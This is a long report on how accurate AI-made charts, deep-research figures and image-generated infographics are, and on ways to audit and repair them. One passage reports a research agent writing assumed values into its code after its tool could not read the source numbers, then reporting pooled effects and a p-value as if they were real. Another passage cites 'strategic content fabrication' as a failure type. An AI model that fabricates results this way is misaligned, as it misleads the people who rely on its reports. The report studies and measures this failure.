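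Overall scores for appearance ranged from 5.6 out of 10 for Gemma 2, a small open model, to 7.5 for OpenAI's o1. The models therefore failed between a quarter and nearly half of the checks, but many of those checks were about things like readable labels and colors. *VisEval*, an earlier test (2024), shows charts in which the code inverted the vertical axis or sorted the categories in the wrong order, but it doesn't report how often particular designs occurred.

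Advice on chart design raised o1's score for appearance slightly, from 7.5 to 7.8. Claude 3.7 scored 8.9 when it could look at its own chart and revise it over up to 25 steps. Suleymanli and colleagues did not test Claude 3.7 without revisions, so it is uncertain how much the revisions contributed to its score. These models are now outdated.

The missing rate would be easy to measure because a program can read the axis settings. A researcher could take a few dozen tables in which the values differ only slightly, ask for a bar chart of each, and calculate each chart's lie factor. Repeating the test with the word "impactful" added to the request would show whether that word changes the lie factors. A human would still have to judge whether the selected period misleads or the title overstates the data.

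### Inspecting a generated chart

The best place to start is the code, because it shows choices that aren't visible in the finished chart, such as which rows the program dropped. The commands below are Matplotlib's, but other plotting libraries have equivalents.

1. Find out where the numbers come from. The program should read them from the source record. If the model typed them into the code, compare each one with the record. Suleymanli and colleagues saw typed-in values in several models' code, most often from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Values that no record supports are a separate problem, which the next section covers.
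2. List the rows that the program leaves out or combines. Compare the first and last dates with those in the record, and check whether a longer period would change the conclusion. Look for sums and averages that nobody requested.
3. Check the order of the categories, especially if they are dates.
4. Look for commands that change an axis: `ylim` sets its range, `invert_yaxis` turns it upside down, `yscale("log")` makes it logarithmic and `twinx` adds a second one. If `ylim` is missing from a line chart, the axis may still be cut, because Matplotlib then fits it to the data. Adding `print(plt.ylim())` after the plotting commands reveals the actual range. For bars, calculate *a* ÷ (*a* − *t*).
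5. Check what sets the size of each shape. In Matplotlib's `scatter`, the size setting controls a marker's area, so doubling it doubles the area. In `Circle`, the setting is the radius, so doubling it quadruples the area. Remove any 3D effect that doesn't show a third variable.
6. Look at the picture at the size in which readers will see it. This is the time to catch hidden bars, missing labels and a line that looks steep only because the chart is narrow.
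7. Compare the title, labels and notes with the form for the key quantity.

If the result still looks suspicious, the inspector can redraw the full table with the library's default settings and compare the two charts. Tonglet and colleagues tried a version of this to help models answer questions about misleading charts. One model extracted the table from the chart, and another wrote code to redraw it. Accuracy on misleading charts rose significantly for two of the three models tested, with no significant loss on sound charts. The default settings removed inverted axes and uneven scales. An inspector who already has the source record can skip the extraction step, where errors are likely. But redrawing does not restore rows that are missing from the table, and for a line chart the default settings may also truncate the axis.

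Software can take over part of the fourth step. *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (2026) describes Draco, a system that stores design guidelines as logical rules and checks a chart's specification against them. According to Correll and colleagues, one of Draco's strict rules forbids bar charts whose axis doesn't start at zero. These rules are precise, but they need specialized tools and can't be used to judge whether the chosen period is fair.

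A person has to judge whether a line chart that doesn't start at zero is misleading. Correll and colleagues accept such axes where small changes matter, as with share prices or carbon dioxide levels in the air. They advise designers to decide how large a change would be important, then choose a range that makes a change of that size look important. They also cite an experiment in which readers judged the size of effects most accurately when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the data vary. A person checking a model's chart can likewise decide, before looking at it, how large the change should look.

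## Charts whose numbers an AI system gathered itself

A deep research system takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Some of these systems now add charts. Google's product announcement *Deep Research Max* lists charts and infographics inside reports among the features of the company's research agent. Unlike the charts in the previous section, which started from a table that someone supplied, these charts use numbers that the system had to find itself. Such a chart can be drawn flawlessly and still mislead, because the system may not have found every number it needed.

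### Planning a chart before finding the data

Most of these systems decide what a chart will show before finding out whether the numbers are available. *Multimodal DeepResearcher* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example. The system searches the web and takes notes, then writes the report, putting a detailed description of each chart, including its data, where the chart should go. A model turns each description into code. A second model examines a picture of the finished chart and requests improvements, up to three times. Because the second model receives only the picture, it can detect an unreadable label but not whether a value came from a source.

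Later systems check the numbers too. In *CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a short plan with a title, chart type, axes, source and purpose. One plan calls for a bar chart of the "estimated adoption level" of AI technologies such as chatbots and robotics in restaurants. A second model draws the chart, and a final check compares the plotted values with the material the system collected. The system in *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checks earlier, looking for data for each planned chart and comparing sources before drawing. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) adds a verifier that must approve every stage, but its system also specifies the charts before the main research begins.

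Suppose a plan calls for a chart of the share of electricity from renewable sources in ten countries over ten years, which requires 100 values. The best source the system finds covers only six of the countries, so 40 values are missing, but the plan still calls for ten lines. A language model can easily fill the gap by extending a trend or copying a neighboring country's level. In the finished chart, all ten lines look equally reliable, and the link below them leads to a real source on the right topic.

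*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a similar case. An agent was combining the results of several trials, but one source had its numbers in images that the agent's web tool couldn't read. The tool returned a message saying it could not fabricate or estimate the numbers. The agent then wrote assumed average weight gains into its code, alongside some genuine inputs, and reported pooled effects with confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. The paper describes this type of failure as rare. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies 19% of the failures it examined, not 19% of reports, as "strategic content fabrication".

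### Tracing every value

Yue and colleagues measured how often the values in such charts have a source. In their October 2026 study, seven systems wrote reports on the same 100 topics, which Yang and colleagues had taken from the websites of Pew Research, Our World in Data and the Open Knowledge Foundation. An auditing model, GPT-5.4, then read the numbers off each chart and tried to trace them in two stages:

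1. It looked for each value in the source that the system had given for the chart, using the matching rules and 10% tolerance described earlier.
2. If that did not settle the matter, it searched the open web for the same quantity.

The table shows each result as a share of all the values the system displayed. "Wrong" combines errors from both stages. The first row is the researchers' own method, frame-evidence co-adaptation. EvoScientist is a general research agent that can also run code.

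| System | Correct in given source | Correct elsewhere on the web | Wrong | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-evidence co-adaptation | 82.7% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60.7% | 2.4% | 15.4% | 21.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.0% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 31.2% |
| TVIR | 32.0% | 5.4% | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| EvoScientist | 28.4% | 0.7% | 21.2% | 49.6% |
| Multimodal DeepResearcher | 8.5% | 1.3% | 13.5% | 76.8% |
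| CogGen | 5.6% | 3.8% | 9.6% | 81.0% |

In total, 63% of the values in OpenAI's charts were correct, compared with 59% for Perplexity and 86% for the new method.

A value marked "not found" may still be correct. The system may have invented it, but it may also have taken it from a page that the auditor's search missed, or calculated it from other figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program for tracing numbers in papers by AI agents left many claims unverified, but human annotators judged 72% of the unverified claims traceable in one sample and 57% in another. These percentages don't carry over to charts made from web data, but they are a good reason not to count every untraced value as an invention.

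As with citations in text, a valid source link was weak evidence that a chart's values were right. Every chart from OpenAI's system came with a source, and 99% of those sources were accessible and relevant, but only 61% of the values agreed with them. TVIR's links were almost as good, but only 32% of its values agreed with the given source. Some sources did not contain the value, like the six-country source in the example. Others contradicted it, which happened with 11% of the values from OpenAI's system, 5% of Perplexity's and 0.2% of the new method's.

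### Why checking afterwards achieves little

Yue and colleagues also tested whether a checker can correct a chart's values after the plan is set. They built a system modeled on CogGen, with a checker that compares each plotted value with the evidence collected for that chart and corrects it if the evidence contains the right figure. The checker can't search again or change the plan. In 20 randomly chosen reports, checking raised the share of supported values from 11.1% to 19.2%. Some of the unsupported values may be true, since this test didn't include a search of the open web.

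The researchers then simulated a perfect filter, which kept a chart only if every value in it could be traced to the retrieved evidence. The number of charts per report fell from 6.00 to 1.45, and a model's rating of the reports' use of visuals fell from 2.82 to 1.73 out of 5. In the ten-country example, such a filter would delete the 60 sourced values along with the 40 invented ones.

This experiment shows that filtering is wasteful, but it probably exaggerates how much readers lose. A reader loses little when a chart of untraceable numbers disappears, and the overall quality rating fell only from 3.09 to 2.91. Quality ratings may also depend very little on whether the numbers are real. When Tian and colleagues replaced full web pages with short search excerpts as the material for their reports, the share of claims that human checkers could support fell from 76% to 50%, but the average quality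 score barely changed (0.499 with full pages and 0.502 with excerpts). The checkers examined only five reports per system, but the drop is large.

Tian and colleagues had more success with checking than Yue and colleagues, reporting that it cut the rate of hallucinated chart data in CogGen from 67% to 28%. One possible reason is that Yue and colleagues limited the initial search to two rounds of three queries, with three results per query, which may have given CogGen less material than usual. The two studies also judged support differently. Tian and colleagues compared values with the material CogGen had collected, while Yue and colleagues started from the source given with the chart, and only 26% of CogGen's charts had one.

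### Changing the plan to fit the evidence

Frame-evidence co-adaptation separates the question a chart should answer from the plan for answering it. The "frame" is the plan: what to measure, how to arrange it (by country and year, for instance), and which places and dates to cover. The question stays fixed, but the plan can change before anything is drawn:

1. The system searches for data that fit the plan and copies the values from their sources.
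2. A language model compares the plan with the data. If the data support the measure, the arrangement and the coverage, it accepts the plan.
3. Otherwise, a model revises the plan to suit the data and the search resumes. The model also receives the plans that have already failed, so that it doesn't propose them again.
4. If no plan works within four rounds, the system drops the chart.

For the electricity chart, the obvious revision is to show only the six countries that have data. The drawing stage can set colors and shapes but can't change the values. The system then rewrites the report's outline to match the charts it was able to make.

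In the first round, 24.5% of the initial plans passed. Another 54.1% passed in a later round, and the system dropped the remaining 21.4%. About three-quarters of the plans therefore needed something the first search did not find, which supports the researchers' view that fixed plans are a large part of the problem.

To find out which part of the method helped, Yue and colleagues removed parts of it:

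| Version | Charts per report | Correct values | Overall quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, fixed plan | 3.16 | 77.7% | 3.70 |
| Repeated searches, fixed plan | 4.46 | 70.3% | 3.82 |
| Repeated searches, revisable plan | 8.63 | 86.1% | 3.89 |

Searching more without changing the plan produced more charts but made them less accurate. Allowing the plan to be revised then nearly doubled the number of charts and raised accuracy by 16 percentage points.

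In the first row, with a single search and no revisions, 78% of the values were correct, against 9% for CogGen, which ran on the same language models. Revision can't explain that gap. A more likely explanation is that the system copies values directly from sources and doesn't draw a chart until the data match the plan. Simpler systems can adopt those two rules. Revision mainly adds charts that such strict rules would otherwise eliminate.

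Four rounds produced 2.7 times as many charts as one round but used only 58% more tokens (the word fragments that models process). The second round alone doubled the number of charts, and overall quality hardly improved after that.

If a revised plan drops countries that publish no electricity data, a chart of the remaining six can give the wrong impression of the original ten even if every value is correct, because the missing countries may differ from the rest. The audit can't detect this problem, so the title should state the new scope and the text should name the missing countries. If the reader's decision depends on one of those countries, a chart with a visible gap is more useful than a complete chart of the others.

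### How much the ranking proves

Yue and colleagues designed both the winning method and the test, and their auditor is a language model. They do not report comparing its verdicts with those of people who traced the same values. The auditor could have misread values from crowded charts or missed evidence in the sources, although it applied the same procedure to every system.

The comparison also mixes old and new models. The researchers ran the new method and four other systems on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, while OpenAI's and Perplexity's products used their own models. This makes the new method's lead over the commercial products more impressive. But the poor results for CogGen and Multimodal DeepResearcher may reveal little about how those designs would perform with a current model.

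The 10% tolerance favors systems that guess well. If the true share of renewable electricity is 40%, an invented 43% counts as correct. Many national statistics change slowly, so a model can often come that close from memory or by extending a trend. The audit measures whether a value is close to the true figure or to the figure in its source, but it can't show where the system got the value.

The new method's lead over OpenAI's system was clear in the automatic audit but not in human judgments. Three graduate students compared anonymous reports on 20 topics, and the majority decided each comparison. They judged the new method's numbers more faithful than Multimodal DeepResearcher's on 18 topics and TVIR's on 15. The new method won against OpenAI's system on 7 topics, tied on 8 and lost on 5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

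Part of the explanation may be the number of values each system displays. The new method's reports averaged 8.6 charts with 21 values each, or about 180 values per report. At its not-found rate of 12.3%, about 22 of them had no traceable source. OpenAI's reports averaged 2.7 charts with 4.2 values each, or about 11 values per report, of which two or three were untraceable. A reader who checked one value at random would be more likely to find its source with the new method, but a reader who checked a whole report would find more untraceable values in the new method's. The study doesn't report how many charts had every value correct.

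### Other audits

No independent group appears to have repeated this value-by-value audit on charts from deep research systems. The closest test is by Ma and colleagues, who also rank their own system first. They scored each chart's consistency with its cited sources from 0 to 100. Versions of their system, TVIR, scored 77 to 79, compared with 67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search, 56 for Manus, 40 for Genspark, 8 for Perplexity and 6 for Grok.

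Those scores measure something different from the October audit. A chart loses points when it contradicts its source, but not when the source lacks the value, so an invented line for a seventh country would not lower the score. That may be one reason TVIR did well in this test and poorly in the audit, although it also ran on newer models here.

Perplexity scored low for a different reason. Its average was 8, and a chart with a usable source gets at least 10 points however many contradictions it contains, so some reports must have had no charts or had charts without usable sources. In the October study, however, every chart from Perplexity's system had a source. Ma and colleagues used the company's website, whereas Yue and colleagues used its programming interface, so results for one may not apply to the other.

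Numbers are easier to trace when the system works from a database instead of the web, but the system can still misstate what it retrieves. For *DataSTORM* (2026), one of the researchers compared 50 numerical claims from 18 generated reports with the database queries cited for them. None of the queries retrieved substantively wrong data, but five of the claims (10%) misstated the result, and two were unclear. The claims came from the text, not from charts, and with a sample of 50, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%.

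Software can do part of the tracing. The program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues looks for each number in an agent's files and scores how well the surrounding words identify the right experiment and metric. To guard against coincidence, it compares that match with matches for nearby decoy numbers. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators judged 78 (92%) traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, so a person has to examine the rest.

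Someone auditing a single chart can ask the system for a table with one row per plotted value, giving the unit, entity, period, source and exact passage, with the source left blank where there is none. Because a model can invent a passage as easily as a number, the auditor should then open the sources, starting with those for the values that make up the key quantity. For the electricity chart, an accurate table would have 60 complete rows and 40 with no source, and the chart should leave out those 40 values.

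## Infographics and counted pictures made by image generators

The charts in the last two sections came from code, which calculates the size of each bar from a number. At a scale of six pixels per million dollars, the invented company's revenue of $50 million, $40 million and $45 million gives bars 300, 240 and 270 pixels tall. Image generators don't do this calculation. Many start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps, guided by the words of the request. The result is a grid of colored pixels with no link between a bar and the value it stands for.

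An infographic can have the right label beside a bar of the wrong height. To print "$40 million", the model only has to copy text from the request, but the bar's height depends on its ratio to the other bars, which the request doesn't state. Suppose revenue falls by 20% and the first bar is 300 pixels tall. If the model draws the second bar 270 pixels tall instead of 240, the fall looks like 10%, which is a lie factor of 0.5.

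An experiment in *ChartGalaxy++* suggests that current image generators handle text better than geometry. The researchers gave the models a detailed description of an existing infographic, including the wording, position and size of its elements, and compared the resulting picture with the description. Four commercial models, among them OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 86 to 89 out of 100 for text but only 38 to 43 for position and size. The position and size score doesn't show how many bars had the wrong height, because a bar of the right size also loses points for standing slightly to one side. Ideogram 4, which was trained on requests that specify where each element goes, scored only 47 on the same measure.

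### Infographics made from supplied data

The main test of infographics, *IGenBench*, gives image generators all the data they need. It uses 600 published infographics of 30 types, selected from more than 42,000 collected from websites such as Statista. For each one, a language model extracted the data and described the design, and people corrected its mistakes. The prompt consists of the description followed by the data.

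Another language model then answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures, 5,259 for the full set of 600. Any doubt counted as a failure. The section on checkers covers how well this judge agreed with people. The table shows results for five of the ten image generators. The first four columns each cover one kind of question: whether all the data appear correctly, whether sizes match the values, whether the items are in the right order, and whether the title is right.

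| Model | Data complete | Sizes | Order | Title | All checks | Whole infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84% | 86% | 90% | 98% | 90% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 34% | 37% | 47% | 95% | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 38% | 48% | 44% | 60% | 55% | 12% |
| Nano Banana | 18% | 31% | 27% | 65% | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen-Image | 10% | 13% | 19% | 56% | 36% | 1% |
| Average of all ten | 21% | 26% | 27% | 54% | 39% | 7% |

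Completeness and sizes were the weakest points, both on average and for the best model. Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, shows the gap between text and shapes most clearly. It got 95% of titles right but passed only 37% of the size checks.

Each infographic had about 8.8 checks on average (5,259 ÷ 600). If Nano Banana Pro's errors were independent, about 40% of its infographics would have none (0.90^8.8). The actual share was 49%, so the errors cluster somewhat in certain infographics. GPT-Image-1.5's errors cluster much more. If they were independent, about 0.5% of its infographics would be error-free, but 12% were. That is twice the rate of Seedream 4.5, even though Seedream 4.5 passed more checks overall.

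Nano Banana Pro's faulty infographics would be hard to recognize because they failed an average of only 1.7 checks each (about 526 failures across about 306 infographics). One prompt asked for 15 bubbles showing the world's most visited websites, sized by number of visits. Nano Banana Pro drew 16 and gave some the wrong color. A reader would have to count the bubbles to notice the extra one.

The distortion rate could be well below the 51% of infographics with a fault, because a missing icon counts as a fault, just as a missing value does. But the judge assessed sizes by looking at the picture instead of measuring it, so it may have passed some bars that were the wrong size.

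Anyone who receives such a picture can make that measurement in an ordinary image editor by dividing the height of one bar in pixels by the height of another and comparing the result with the ratio in the data. For the invented company's first two quarters, the ratio should be 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, but bars of 300 and 270 pixels give 1.11.

### Newer models and harder requests

The ten models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a newer open model, released in May, that passed 51% of the checks and got 4% of infographics fully right. Its successor, described in *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), had the best result of any open model in September but still scored below the strongest commercial models.

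*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested the newest commercial image generators on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. One of the nine groups of prompts, on quantity and precision, asks for things like large numbers of objects, exact ratios and precise readings on a ruler, which an infographic may also need. The paper also tested two language models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to write a web page that draws the picture with code. Each score is the percentage of pictures that met every hard requirement.

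| System | Quantity and precision | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 14.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 15.1 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't predict how often a model would get an ordinary infographic right, but they are useful for comparing systems. On quantity and precision, pictures drawn by GPT-6 Astra's code scored more than twice as high as those from the best image generator. The true gap may be larger, because the scoring program dropped pictures in which it could not locate the relevant objects. It did so more often for weaker systems, which were therefore scored on their more legible pictures. A language model rated the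 code-drawn pictures less attractive, at 4.6 out of 10 against 5.5 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Much of the advantage comes from working out the details before drawing. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each request before passing it to GPT-Image-2.5, the image generator's score for quantity and precision rose from 13.2 to 24.3, more than half of the way to the 31.6 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored by writing code itself. The score rose most, from 6.5 to 55.8, for prompts that require a calculation, such as a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can work out what each die should show, which leaves the image generator with a simpler task. But PromptEnhancer, a smaller model made for rewriting prompts, barely changed the overall score.

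### Requests without data

Nano Banana Pro did far worse in *When AI Lies with Charts* (2026), which found at least one misleading element in 99 of the 100 infographics the generator made on 20 subjects. A human expert and an AI model examined the infographics using the taxonomy of misleading charts by Lo and colleagues.

The prompts apparently named a subject without supplying data, so the image generators had to recall numbers from their training or make them up. The researchers list "fabricated data" among the recurring faults, and they found that bad data and internal contradictions were more prominent than in the charts Lo and colleagues had collected from the web. The study therefore mainly measures invention, whereas *IGenBench* measures how well a model turns supplied data into a picture.

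The same generator made flawless infographics 49% of the time when it had the data. The difference between 1% and 49% isn't due only to supplying the data, because the two studies also looked for different faults. The taxonomy includes problems as mild as a missing title, so an infographic can easily have at least one. The result still shows that users shouldn't trust the numbers in an infographic if their request didn't contain any.

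Maps made this way have a similar weakness. In *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps*, Sobczak and Gołębiowska (2026) had eight tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, make 88 maps each. Thematic maps show how something varies from place to place, and these covered subjects including population density and average July temperature. The prompts specified the area, map type and colors, and asked for a title, legend, labels and borders, but apparently included no table of values.

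The maps' titles, layout and style received some of the highest ratings. The lowest went to the thematic data, place names and borders, the parts a reader needs to learn anything from the map. Quality depended most on the tool, then on the area shown. Sobczak and Gołębiowska report how the elements ranked but not how many maps had a wrong value, so an error rate can't be calculated from their results.

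They partly blame the lack of a connection to reliable geographic data. Mapping software, which has that connection, takes each region's border from a geographic file, looks up the region's value in a table and chooses the matching color from the legend. An image generator has to draw the border from what it learned in training, and nothing ensures that the color it paints inside matches the legend, even if the prompt includes the right value.

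### Pictures that stand for a count

A picture can also show a number by repeating an object. An icon array represents a risk as a grid of small figures, with the affected people in a different color. For the stroke trial, it would have 1,000 figures per group, with two colored in the placebo group and one in the drug group. To keep the key quantity, an image generator would have to draw the right number of figures and color the right number of them.

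In 2025, image generators could not reliably draw the number of objects requested, even when it was 15 or fewer. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with prompts for one to 15 objects, such as 13 chairs on a wooden floor, and graduate students counted the objects in the pictures. The best model, Google's Imagen 3, drew the right number for 43% of the prompts. Success rates were roughly 60% to 80% for up to five objects and 10% to 30% for six to ten, and most models were below 10% for 11 to 15. Splitting a large number into smaller groups in the prompt generally didn't help.

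Even those rates overstate how often a single picture is right, because each model had four attempts at a prompt and needed only one correct picture. If all prompts were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 43% success rate would mean that about 13% of individual pictures were right (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). The true share would be higher if some prompts were much easier than others, but it could not exceed 43%.

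Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, extended the range to 100 objects. They scored how close each picture came to the requested number:

score = 1 − |counted − requested| ÷ requested, with a minimum of 0.

A picture with 40 raccoons instead of 50 scores 0.8, but it would count as wrong by the 2025 standard. Three object-detection programs counted the objects. The table shows average scores for prompts that asked for one kind of object. SDXL and FLUX.2 are open general-purpose models, and the other two are methods for controlling what appears in a picture.

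| System | 1–25 objects | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| CountGen | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Five commercial systems, tested on a smaller set of prompts, showed the same decline. None reached 0.75 for up to 25 objects or exceeded 0.16 for more than 75 objects.

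The scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Half of the prompts deliberately asked for features that make objects hard to count, such as blur, cropping or overlap. The scoring also weighted each detected object by the program's confidence in it, so a correct picture could lose points. When Wadhwa and colleagues counted every detected object in full, FLUX.2's score still fell from 0.61 to 0.11 across the range.

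Counting the objects in a picture becomes unreliable above 50. For pictures meant to contain 76 to 100 objects, human counters often disagreed, and the programs' counts matched theirs only loosely. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat the results above 50 as a stress test. The decline from the first column to the second is better established. OpenAI's pictures are also old, made with DALL-E 3 in early 2025.

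One possible explanation for the decline is that objects run into each other. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects and the model places *n* of them at random. Whenever two land in the same place, they merge into one. For small numbers, the expected loss is about

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2*M*.

If a model placed objects at random in a picture with room for 200, a request for ten would lose about 0.2 of an object on average to collisions. A request for 50 would lose about six, roughly 25 times as many for five times the objects. If the model always chose an empty place, it would lose none. This fits the higher average score for prompts asking for a grid, 0.45 compared with about 0.3 for those asking for a natural scene or a random arrangement. But a grid could also help by keeping objects large and easy to detect, and collisions can't explain why a model draws too many objects, like the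 16th bubble.

An icon array of 1,000 people would have the advantage of a grid, but it needs ten times as many objects as the largest request in that test. Small mistakes would also matter a lot. If the generator drew 700 figures for the placebo group and colored two, the risk would look like 0.29% instead of 0.2%. One extra colored figure in the drug group would erase the drug's apparent benefit, and one extra in the placebo group would double it.

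Anyone checking such a picture therefore has to count the colored and uncolored figures separately. Wadhwa and colleagues describe a prompt for three cats and two dogs that produces five cats. The total is right, but scoring cats and dogs separately gives only 1 − ½ × (2/3 + 1) = 1/6.

With code, the count is exact. This draws the placebo group as 25 rows of 40 dots, two of them red:

```
for i in range(1000):
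    shade = "red" if i < 2 else "lightgray"
    plt.scatter(i % 40, i // 40, color=shade)
```

Changing the 2 to a 1 gives the drug group. A designer who wants human figures instead of dots can have an image generator draw one figure and use the program to copy it 1,000 times. Anyone can check the total by counting one row and one column.

Readers can't do that check on a picture of a crowd. If careful counters disagree on counts of fewer than 100 objects, a reader can't get the number 1,000 from a mass of faces, so the caption has to give it.

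### Choosing between an image and code

*InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing the same infographics. In the direct route, the image generator Qwen-Image drew the whole picture from the prompt. In the code route, a language model wrote a web page or vector file, which stores shapes and text as separate objects instead of pixels. In the paper's own layered system, an image generator draws the background and illustrations, and code adds the text, numbers and charts. The system then checks the result and repairs the parts that fail.

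The researchers used the 600 *IGenBench* prompts and a new test of 200 requests, each with source documents. Every method except the direct route received these documents. An infographic passed only if it met every requirement and had no other critical error.

| Route | 600 prompts: all checks | 600 prompts: whole infographics | 200 requests: whole infographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct image (Qwen-Image) | 43% | 2% | 17.5% |
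| Page drawn by code | 82% | 32% | 23.0% |
| Layers without repair | 88% | 45% | 23.5% |
| Layers with repair | 93% | 59% | 28.5% |

The 2% understates what image generators can do, because Qwen-Image is far from the best. Nano Banana Pro scored 49% in the original test, compared with 32% for the code route. Hu and colleagues found that code does better, but they used different prompts. The infographic prompts also ask for icons and illustrations, which are awkward to draw with code, and about 4% of the attempts to write a page gave no valid output. GPT-6 Astra may also write better drawing code than the language model used for the code route here.

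The layered system's lead over Nano Banana Pro, 59% to 49%, comes from comparing two separate studies, so it is less certain than the comparisons within the table. Qwen-Image passed 36% of checks in the original study but 43% in this one. There is stronger evidence for the effect of repair, which raised the share of flawless infographics by 14 percentage points (95% interval 10.4 to 17.6).

The differences were much smaller on the 200 new requests, which the researchers designed themselves. Without repair, the layered system did barely better than the code route, and even with repair it failed more than 70% of the time. It met all the critical requirements in 61.5% of cases, so many of the failures were over lesser details.

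For a single chart with a few labels, ordinary plotting code is the simplest safe choice, provided someone checks the axes and the selection of data. A layered system makes sense when the design also needs illustrations. An image generator alone is suitable if no shape in the picture represents a quantity, or if someone will measure every bar and count every icon before publication. Having the image generator in the layered system also draw the text and numbers lowered the text accuracy score from 96.5 to 85.2.

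### Tying each value to its source

Before drawing anything, the layered system writes a plan with an entry for each piece of information. The entry for one label in an infographic about the stroke trial could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | "0.2%" |
| Source passage | "20 of 10,000 people on the placebo had a stroke" |
| Drawn by | Code |
| Position | Above the placebo bar |
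| Connected to | The placebo bar, and a headline that uses the same figure |
| Checks | The text is exact, the passage supports it, and nothing covers it |

If the system can't find a source passage for a factual statement, it leaves the statement out. Code copies exact wording and numbers from the plan, so the image generator can't change them. Each object in the finished infographic stays linked to its entry in the plan, so a checking program can trace a faulty label back to its source.

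Every check ends in a pass, a fail or "unknown". For text and shapes drawn by code, the program can read the exact wording and position from the file. It relies on a model to judge illustrations and whether a passage supports a claim, and it marks doubtful cases as unknown.

Suppose the arrow from the "0.2%" label points to the drug bar. The repair then goes as follows:

1. The system looks up what the label and arrow are connected to, and lists everything that a correction could affect.
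2. It tries a small change, such as moving the end of the arrow to the placebo bar.
3. It repeats the affected checks, since the new arrow might cover another number or the note that gives the source.
4. It keeps the change only if the faulty item now passes or fewer critical problems remain. No critical check that passed before may now fail, and nothing outside the affected part may get worse.
5. If no small change works, it restores the previous version and tries again with a larger part of the infographic.

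Asking an image generator for a new picture instead may fix the arrow but spoil a number that was right. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on 120 infographics that needed repair. Local repair fixed 86% of the critical errors that the system detected and changed 12% of the picture's area on average. Redrawing the whole picture fixed 75%, changed 67% of the area and introduced more new errors. Local repair without the list of connected items fixed 79%, so keeping track of the connections helps. The system missed about 9% of the critical errors and so could not repair them.

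The links to source passages also made a difference. Without them, the system's score for preserving the required facts fell from 91.6 to 84.2.

All of this protects only the information in the plan. If the plan for the stroke infographic contains only "50% lower" and a supporting passage, the infographic can pass every check without giving the denominator. Whoever orders the infographic should therefore make each compulsory field on the form for the key quantity a required entry in the plan.

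## Dramatized examples made from records

A story usually presents one case, while an infographic can show hundreds, so a story's readers have to guess how closely the other cases resemble the one in the story. The choice of case therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the numbers.

Suppose a trade association has 1,000 reports of invoice fraud, in which a thief emails a small business a bill with false bank details. The median loss is $200 and the 99th percentile is $20,000, so only about ten businesses lost more than $20,000. One report reads: "Bakery. Paid supplier's invoice to false account. Lost $25,000, none recovered." If someone asks a language model to bring the problem to life, it could write:

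"What happened to Maria could happen to any business. The ovens were still warm when she opened the email. She was exhausted after a long week and paid the invoice without checking it. She lost $25,000 and had to give up her plan to open a second shop."

The warm ovens, the name and the ruined plan are invented. The cause is also invented, since the report doesn't mention exhaustion or a failure to check. The thief might have broken into the supplier's real email account, in which case checking the sender's address would not have helped. The story also uses the phrase "any business" instead of giving a frequency.

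Deleting the inventions would not be enough. "A bakery paid a supplier's invoice into a false account and lost $25,000" agrees with the report in every detail, but readers with no other information may take the loss as typical. They would then be far off:

| | If the bakery were typical | In the 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Typical loss | $25,000 | $200 |
| Total loss | $25 million | About $1.4 million |
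| Businesses that lost $25,000 or more | About 500 | About 7 |

The last two figures for the reports are estimates that assume the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, as is common for financial losses. The standard deviation of that curve is ln(20,000 ÷ 200) ÷ 2.33 ≈ 1.98, which makes the average loss 200 × e^(1.98² ÷ 2) ≈ $1,400. Readers who took the bakery's loss as typical would overstate the typical loss by a factor of 125 and the total by a factor of about 18.

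A writer can keep the bakery and still give the rate. If exactly seven businesses lost that much, the story could be:

"A bakery paid its supplier's invoice, but the bank details in the email belonged to a thief. The bakery lost $25,000 and recovered none of it. Of 1,000 businesses that reported invoice fraud last year, only seven lost that much or more, and half lost $200 or less."

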